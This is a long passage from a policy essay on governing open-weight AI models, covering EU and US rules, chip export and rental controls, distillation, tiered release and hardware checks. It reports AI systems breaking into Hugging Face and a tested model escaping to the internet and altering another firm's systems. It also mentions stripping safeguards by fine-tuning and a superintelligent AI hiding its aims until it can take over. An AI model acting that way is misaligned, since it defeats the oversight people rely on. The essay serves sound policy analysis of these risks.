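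By that test, action against criminal hacking with open models can wait, even if the hacking does billions of dollars of damage. Many companies and developers sincerely support open weights, and he thinks that fighting them would use up the safety movement's goodwill and still fail. He would state his prediction honestly and wait.

Alexander also sees a benefit in waiting. An open model is the only kind that users can truly own, without a company deciding what they may do with it. If defenders cope better than he expects, society will have kept that freedom.

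Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own position is that AI might go from slightly helping a biological attack to enabling a catastrophic one before anyone attempts an attack. If someone attempts one at random, once every two years on average, and this transition takes six months, there is a 78 per cent chance that it passes without an attempt, and so without a warning. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it tripled their number, the chance of no warning would still be 47 per cent, and lowering it to 10 per cent would take about nine times the original number. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that his reply holds only if terrorism increases very greatly.

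The summer of 2026 offers some support for his other reply, that hacking alone will alarm governments enough. Aspen Digital records that members of Congress introduced two bills to control the most powerful models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. One would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and the other would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Those powers suit closed models, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. They would do nothing about weights that people had already downloaded, so governments can react quickly to an alarm and still fail to address the next danger.

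Some harms may occur without a smaller incident first to serve as a warning. The damage from a contagious disease is not proportional to the skill of the person who releases it. Several attempts might fail unnoticed in private laboratories, and the first to succeed could start a pandemic. Alexander himself puts takeover by a superintelligent AI in this category, since such a system would have strong reason to appear harmless until it could act decisively. Research on preventing a takeover might also take years, so he favours starting it before any sign of trouble appears.

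His argument for patience supports delaying restrictions but not defences, which supporters of open models have no reason to oppose. A government could ban nothing and still use the buffer to repair hospital computers. If it neither restricted models nor built defences, it would face the first disaster with no more protection than it has now, and no later ban could withdraw the models already in circulation.

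### What a programme of defence would contain

Toner lists measures against cyberattacks and biological attacks, which she calls a sketch because she isn't a specialist in either field. Against cyberattacks, she suggests training critical infrastructure operators, building the latest models into security products before attackers get equivalents, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests DNA screening and disease monitoring, as Amodei does, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and treatments that work against many pathogens.

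In cybersecurity, most of the extra effort now needs to go into fixing flaws. The American government announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities, and ordered its own agencies to deal first with flaws exposed to the internet, already under attack or easy to exploit automatically. Aspen Digital doubts that this will help a small water company, which may have nobody able to judge whether a model's warning is real. It wants the government to provide a catalogue of suitable models and tools, worked examples, training and people who can check the results, arguing that handing out models without this support would only create more noise.

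Many of these measures work regardless of who has the best model, but others depend on restricting access temporarily. A new model gives defenders a head start only if attackers don't have it yet. Anthropic has tried to provide that head start while limiting access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, but cannot use the model directly. Security professionals have also been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October.

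Unrepaired flaws also need to be kept secret. Until a repair is ready, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the company had recorded the flaw before publishing the hash.

There is therefore some tension in wanting defence instead of control, as Schneier does. Aspen Digital has good grounds to criticise Washington for restricting models when it should be helping the people who need protection. A government order made Mythos 5 and Fable 5 unavailable for more than two weeks in June, and Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in without the best American models. Organisations now have to plan for losing access during an emergency. These are reasons to give more defenders access, and to do it sooner, but they do not show that defenders would be better off if attackers had received Mythos on the same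 day.

Another buffer has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. With their safeguards switched off for the test, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, but K3.1 Pro could not. Martin cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open models are likely to reach today's closed frontier during 2027. The owners of real networks have until then to prepare, unless a company with a model that strong publishes it sooner.

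## Rules on release, hosting and use

A government cannot recall weights that people have already copied, and the argument is right that one country's rules don't reach a copy on a private server. But most people who use an open model depend on companies to publish it, store the files and run them. Those companies have offices, staff and bank accounts in particular countries, so national rules can reach them much more easily.

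| Where law can act | Who is covered | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Companies with offices, customers or assets in the country | Developers abroad that can do without that market; models below the law's thresholds |
| Sites that host weights | Hugging Face and similar platforms | Sites abroad, file-sharing networks, anyone who already has a copy |
| Cloud companies | Firms that run the model for customers or rent out the hardware | Clouds abroad, people with their own servers, small models on personal computers |
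| Businesses that deploy the model | Banks, shops, hospitals, software companies | Criminals and most private individuals |
| The person who does harm | Anyone the police can identify and arrest | Anonymous attackers, state hackers, people in countries that won't cooperate |

### Hosts, clouds and criminals

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban on dangerous open models would be easier to enforce than people assume. Attackers would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He accepts that a ban would drive the models underground without eliminating them, but points out that governments also outlaw guns and child abuse images even though criminals break those laws.

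His argument is stronger for cloud providers than for hosting sites. One person with a copy of the weights can pass it to thousands of others, so deleting the weights from Hugging Face mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Running a large model unnoticed is harder than sharing its weights. Kimi K3 needs a server with eight data-centre chips, which an attacker who can't afford one has to rent, though smaller models don't need such a server.

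*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that American law also gives the government few ways to restrict the model files themselves. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American firms may supply to a listed company, but it doesn't stop an American from downloading that company's published model. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get freely. The president has emergency powers over foreign trade, but the statute that grants them exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

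Stout expects rules on services and transactions to do better in court, and thinks the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. A company that runs an open model for its customers can see their accounts, payments and requests, but one that only rents out hardware sees much less. Many honest customers rent hardware so that nobody else can read their data.

The criminal law applies whichever model an attacker used. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecution is slow. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that two leading members of the hacking group Scattered Spider received prison sentences in Britain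 in July 2026 for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. Those sentences may deter other hackers, but punishing someone after they had caused a pandemic would be of little use.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, but it exempts open models from some requirements. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. An open developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. Open developers must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

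The EU AI Act's exemptions for openly licensed models do not apply to models that present "systemic risk", as Recital 104 makes clear. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the compliance guide *GPAI Models*, developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

The strongest open models very probably meet this condition. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active weights, so it would have met the condition after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that leading developers were already using in 2024. If it did, its developer, Moonshot, has the same duties in Europe as the developer of a closed model.

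Regulators have been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office can demand information and access to a model, order the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance guide, says the office can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order could stop European companies from offering K3, but it would not remove private copies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

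The EU AI Act treats finished AI systems separately from the models inside them. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, open-source systems are exempt unless their use is high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules. An employer that sorts job applications with an open model will therefore have the same duties as one that uses a closed model. Those duties have not begun. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

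### California, New York and the federal review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

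Neither law exempts open models or requires the state's approval before a release. Both would apply to an American company that published a large enough model. K3 probably falls below the training-compute threshold, because reaching it would have taken about 160 trillion tokens or an enormous amount of later training. Such a threshold can therefore miss a foreign model that comes close to the frontier with much less compute.

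The rules are still developing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

The federal government has its own review, which excludes open models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the June executive order told agencies to devise secret tests of hacking ability and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly creates no power to license or approve models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

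Officials showed companies the White House's finished framework for testing AI models on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open models. The text also rules out interpreting it to restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Xinhua, citing American press reports, says the government could later extend the framework to open models if their abilities increased sharply. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

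For closed models, the review is less voluntary than it looks. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had individually approved. Gao quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

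The exemption therefore lets a developer avoid scrutiny by publishing a model's weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would exempt the new model from the review, even though Meta could not correct a dangerous fault in every copy after release.

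### The dispute of July 2026

American officials had already considered restricting Chinese open models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They discussed putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, issuing an official warning about their models, and using powers over supply chains. They also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all of these proposals.

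Moonshot's launch of K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea, and by then some of its opponents had left the government. On 22 July the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Both limited their complaints to the copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration continued to defend open models in general. Officials also privately discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

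On 24 July the technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, their letter opposing a ban. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

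Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States does and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks open weights hardly matter to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

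His second fear is that people will misuse models or that models won't behave as intended. He accepts that open weights may make these dangers worse, but he rejected the proposed ban because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for compulsory testing of capable models, whether open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

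His case against the ban is convincing when it comes to attackers, because a bank that gives up Kimi doesn't stop a criminal from using it. But some officials have other reasons, such as the worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology or that the models contain hidden flaws. A ban on business use would address both worries, but they have little to do with whether open models defeat safety efforts.

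The administration backed down after the industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. By October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a shift towards procurement bans and technical defences.

In November officials were considering a milder measure, requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. A government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching models, but it would not affect anyone who meant to do harm.

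### Is it pointless to test a model whose safeguards come off?

The common objection to testing open models is that the tested model is not the one criminals will use, because they will have removed its refusals. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a Chinese open model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. (That doesn't show that its instructions would have worked.)

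MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning. This reply is weak because the developer of a closed model still has other controls.

A better approach is to test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The model passes only if the most dangerous version the testers could find is still below the threshold for failing, so removing its refusals later would not change that result. This test suits open models particularly well because it assumes that an attacker controls the weights.

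Such a test can still miss dangers, because attackers may later find a better way of training the model, as happened with Llama 3.1. A cautious regulator would therefore set the limit well below the level of danger it fears. Testing also achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail, while the American review gives officials no formal power to stop even a closed model.

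A regulator doesn't always need the developer's permission to start testing a model. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it released the weights, and the British and American institutes published their joint evaluation on the seventh day. They could not retrain the model without its weights, so their test was less demanding than OpenAI's. But if they had found something alarming, cloud companies and hospitals would have had four days' warning before the weights came out. The institutes had no legal power to make Moonshot delay the release.

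### Tiered release

Some researchers want options between keeping a model closed and releasing it to everyone. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that government safety institutes and outside specialists agree on danger thresholds for particular threats, such as help with making pathogens. Developers could still publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give access to approved scientists. Others could use the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they can't download the weights.

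Restricting downloads to vetted users has failed before. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay with the operator, but its users lack some of the freedom that makes open models useful. Licence terms are no substitute for these controls, as Özcan and colleagues point to reports that people used Meta's later models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

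Supporters of tiered access also admit that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Tiers would work best for a model well ahead of every open rival. Once another developer releases an equally capable open model, vetting mostly burdens honest researchers.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open models

The leading American companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving them this safe harbour if they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule. They would have to publish a model only if it first passed an independent risk evaluation.

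American companies now publish open models voluntarily and one at a time, so businesses can't plan around the next release. The proposal responds to this problem, and it would also give closed developers a reason to accept outside evaluation without a general licensing law. That would be a gain, since the current federal review doesn't cover open models.

But a company that saw little value in the legal protection could decline the bargain, and a Chinese developer would have no use for it. A fixed schedule might also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, and each release would permanently add to what attackers can use. Competition authorities might worry that companies allowed to discuss security would find it easier to coordinate on prices or release dates. The bargain would be safest if evaluators could delay a release indefinitely without the companies losing their legal protection.

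### Safer open models as competition

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should compete with Chinese open models by releasing safer ones. He argues that closed models can't displace the Chinese ones because many customers want cheaper models that they can modify and run themselves. If the United States left this market, he argues, Chinese models with weaker safeguards would spread everywhere. American developers could also share new safety methods through their releases.

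He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. Government agencies that need to customise and run their own models would favour American open ones over closed ones. Closed developers could also sell open developers the right to train on their models' answers, which would make distillation legal and give the closed companies some income from it.

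This could prevent accidents, because a business that switches to a safer model is less likely to lose control of an agent, whatever its reason for switching. The strategy does much less about misuse, because a criminal can still download the dangerous model. Paying for performance could also make matters worse if the new models overtook the Chinese ones in dangerous abilities. The safety standard would have to cover what a model can do after someone retrains it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a model's hacking ability while keeping it first-rate at coding.

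A successful American model might give Chinese developers less commercial reason to publish their own, since they also want foreign customers. It might instead push them to release stronger models sooner. Hedlin's proposal is more promising for biology, where the effects of filtering the training data last longer and customers lose little.

### When the developer is abroad

If a Chinese developer published a model that failed an American or European test, the regulator could order hosting sites and cloud companies under its jurisdiction to stop offering it, and forbid businesses to build it into their products. Most ordinary use would probably end. Amateur criminals who couldn't run the model at home would have to find a foreign supplier, and some would not bother. A well-funded gang would buy a server or rent one abroad. Someone who wanted only a few hundred answers about a virus could get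 them from any foreign service willing to help.

Rules on release, hosting and use are most useful against harms that many people attempt and that require a lot of computing power. They offer little protection from abusive images, which small models already produce, or from a single biological attack. They mainly burden honest users, including security defenders such as Hugging Face. An exception for security work would reduce that burden.

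A government with a large market also has some influence over developers before release. MacCarthy would require any model to pass a safety test before it is sold or offered in the United States, and the EU already sets conditions for its own market. Uren quotes a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, who said in 2025 that companies publish weights partly to win acceptance overseas. A developer that stood to lose its American and European customers might remove a dangerous ability or delay a release.

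A developer might also decide that its remaining customers were enough, particularly if its own government supported it. Small countries have even less influence, since few developers would change a model for them.

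## Controlling the computing power behind open models

Regulators can order local companies to stop offering a dangerous open model, but by then someone has already trained it, and a foreign developer may ignore the regulators. Supporters of compute governance want to act earlier by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres needed for AI development. A developer without enough chips can't train a frontier model, regardless of its views on safety or whether it plans to publish the weights.

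### Why chips are easier to control than weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four features of computing power that make it practical to control. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they provide. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

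The small number of chip suppliers gives the United States government unusual reach. American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the government can influence what a company in Beijing can buy from Taiwan, even though American law can't stop that company from publishing a model.

Sastry and colleagues don't think controlling chips is enough, since some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little computing power. They recommend controls only on industrial-scale computing, because monitoring every small computer would threaten people's privacy. These controls would not cover most private use of open models.

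### Tools that act on training and tools that act on use

| Tool | Effect on training an open model | Effect on running one | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Limit developers in the countries concerned | Limit large services in those countries | Smuggling, renting abroad, locally made chips |
| Reporting of large training runs | Warns the authorities but doesn't stop the run | None | Foreign developers, and runs below the threshold |
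| Customer checks by cloud companies | Can reveal or block a large run | Can cut off a known abuser | People with their own chips, and small customers who look ordinary |
| Chips that verify or limit their own use | Could record or cap a run | Could restrict which models run | Chips already in use have few such features or none |

With a reporting rule, a government could learn months in advance that a powerful open model was coming. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already use training compute to decide which developers have duties. But the thresholds are far too high to catch someone who retrains a published model. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous changes, which remove safeguards, take negligible computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, retraining Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens, the amount used in the heaviest attack in *Deep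 Ignorance*, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, some 50,000 times less than the European threshold.

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, told them to treat certain very large training jobs for foreign customers as a warning sign. In January 2026 the bureau eased its review of licences to sell some advanced chips to China, on condition that the buyers screen remote users.

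These checks work better against training than against misuse. A customer who rents thousands of linked chips for two months is easy to spot, but one who rents a single server for an afternoon could be a criminal, a hospital or a student. An Nvidia B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour at the end of November 2026, according to one price index, so the eight chips that K3 needs would cost about $58 an hour.

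### Why American rules exempted published weights

The same January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also introduced the first American export control on model weights. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau would normally refuse one. The bureau feared that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently, and that others could spread copies around the world.

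Published weights needed no licence. The bureau described this as its general practice, since export rules mostly do not apply to publicly available material. It also judged that, for now, the benefits of letting developers publish outweighed the risks. Licensing would be impractical too, because officials use an export licence to examine a particular recipient before a shipment, and a file posted on a public website has no particular recipient.

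For closed models below the threshold, the bureau reasoned much as the critics do. It argued that their weights were already stored all over the world and that similar models were available from foreign sources, so a control "would be ineffective". The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would need to steal it. Every stronger open release therefore reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

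The bureau also restricted chip exports, because someone without the weights of an advanced model would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own. It gave one group of approved foreign data-centre operators chip allowances meant to keep their computing power about 12 months behind what the most advanced models would need.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights. Between those dates, it applied export law to closed models in a different way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the June directive required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched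 the models off for everyone.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also covers their subsidiaries, wherever they operate. But a Chinese developer could rent chips from a foreign company that had bought them legally. The New York Times, for example, reported that a company was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

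A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

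"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. That training would take more than four and a half years on 760 chips.

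The rule counts linked data centres that work as one towards a single limit, even if a company spreads them across several sites. A company could still hide behind a front company, because the rule depends on the supplier knowing who the customer is. To reduce diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

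The rule targets training and large services. It does not stop an American, European or Malaysian company from running a Chinese open model, and a criminal's few servers would fall far below the limit. It also does not apply to American developers of open models, such as Amazon and Meta.

Early signs suggest that restrictions of this kind slow Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot's plans said the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. This fits Chen's July report, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026), that Moonshot was already seeking more of Nvidia's advanced chips for a successor much larger than K3.

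Longer gaps between releases would give defenders more time even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot were the only leading open developer and each of its models came out two months behind the best closed one. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release, averaging five. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 14 and average eight. If defenders fixed 10 per cent of remaining weaknesses each month, as in the earlier example, 43 per cent would still be open after eight months, compared with 59 per cent after five.

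The real effect could be smaller, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish strong models, though the same rule applies to them. It could be larger if less computing also made each new model weaker. The forecast comes from unnamed people and concerns a complete loss of access, which has not happened. A company that wants the rule relaxed could also have exaggerated the forecast.

### Amodei's case for chip controls, and the problem of distillation

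In his July statement, Amodei makes the strongest claim for these controls, that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". He gives two reasons. Researchers have found that models improve predictably when developers increase the computing, data and number of weights together, a pattern known as scaling laws, and China can manufacture only a limited number of advanced chips. Anthropic therefore opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and wants a crackdown on smuggling.

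He mainly wants to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority. But he also expects the controls to help indirectly against misuse, because they make it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

Military competition with China depends on who has the better model, but a person planning a cyberattack needs only one that is good enough. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had not overtaken the American frontier when it came out in November, but it matched Mythos 5 on new British hacking tests. So even if Amodei is right that China will not overtake the United States, the critics could also be right that Chinese open models will give attackers what they need.

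Distillation weakens the controls because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it, letting them "partially evade chip bans". The practice appears to be widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' answers to train Chinese ones.

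A model that learns only by imitation tends to stay less capable than the model it imitates. But developers also do their own training afterwards, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, so imitation doesn't set a firm limit on capability.

Companies can make distillation harder by looking for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, or by revealing less of how a model reached its answer. But a rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and strict limits also inconvenience honest customers. Some of these defences seem to be working. The Business Times reports that Z.ai delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. One source said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

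That is evidence that one company's precautions slowed another company's open model, contrary to the futility claim. The effect is probably temporary. Once any developer publishes a strong model, others can run their own copies and train on its answers, and no company can stop them by closing their accounts.

### Better algorithms and the shrinking cost of a given ability

Schneier includes export controls on chips in his list of futile measures. His most serious reason is the pace of AI development worldwide, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

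In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and every developer can build a better model with the computing power it already has (the performance effect). The companies with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new abilities first and can keep their lead, even as older abilities spread.

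Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, a developer could reach it with a training run below the European threshold.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls delay a follower. If the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present ability after log *R* / log *g* years. The table compares two assumed yearly gains, threefold and tenfold.

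| Leader's computing compared with the follower's | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 37 months | 18 months |

If chip controls left a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power instead of a third, they would add about 13 months to the delay at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and six at the faster one. Chip controls therefore delay the follower less if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, and in every case the follower eventually reaches the same ability.

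The calculation assumes that the follower's supply of chips stays the same, that it learns of new algorithms as soon as the leader does, and that it doesn't distil. Real lags are shorter than the table implies. Gomes cites Epoch AI data from 2025 in which the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. That fivefold difference would mean a delay of about 18 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster one, but most recent estimates of the lag are between two and seven months. The comparison is crude, because the shares describe whole countries rather than single training runs. Even so, distillation, published methods and chips rented abroad could explain much of the difference. The United States is now trying to limit distillation and the rental of chips abroad.

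On 23 November, with GLM-5.5 late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. If that is true, a developer short of chips can make up for some of the shortage with better engineering.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Gomes cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the test. Epoch's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each to produce with an open model. If the price of that ability fell at the slowest of these rates, a year later the same work would cost about $110. A control that makes large attacks too expensive today may not do so for long.

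### Checking the hardware instead of restricting the model

Gomes accepts that published weights are dangerous and that users can remove their safeguards, but argues that restricting access to open models may move the danger elsewhere. Without a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved services, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can see what they are doing. Gomes favours letting people share models widely while building checks into the hardware used to train and run them.

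Its main example is a proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Manufacturers would seal an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. A developer could use a group of these chips to prove, for instance, that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the model or the data. The owners or governments that set the rules could update them later.

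Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as approved copies on verified hardware, so that nobody can duplicate them without permission.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The record would help most with training, where it would let an outsider confirm a developer's account of how much computing power it had used. Such checks could also support an international agreement to slow AI development.

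The rule on approved copies is harder to reconcile with openness. Gomes writes that the three rules would not restrict what people build or how they deploy it, but the purpose of publishing weights is to let anyone copy and run them. For the most capable models, the rule would either forbid this copying and use or affect only the people whose chips enforced it.

Most of the technology is not ready either. Some processors already have protected areas that can prove which program is running, but most of these are in ordinary processors, which in one study ran language models about 12 times more slowly than AI chips. FlexHEG would mainly require new chips. Gomes concedes that older chips would keep working for years without the checks, and compares this to the gradual phasing out of leaded petrol. But one driver who kept using leaded petrol added only a little pollution, whereas one group with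 a few old servers could run a dangerous model.

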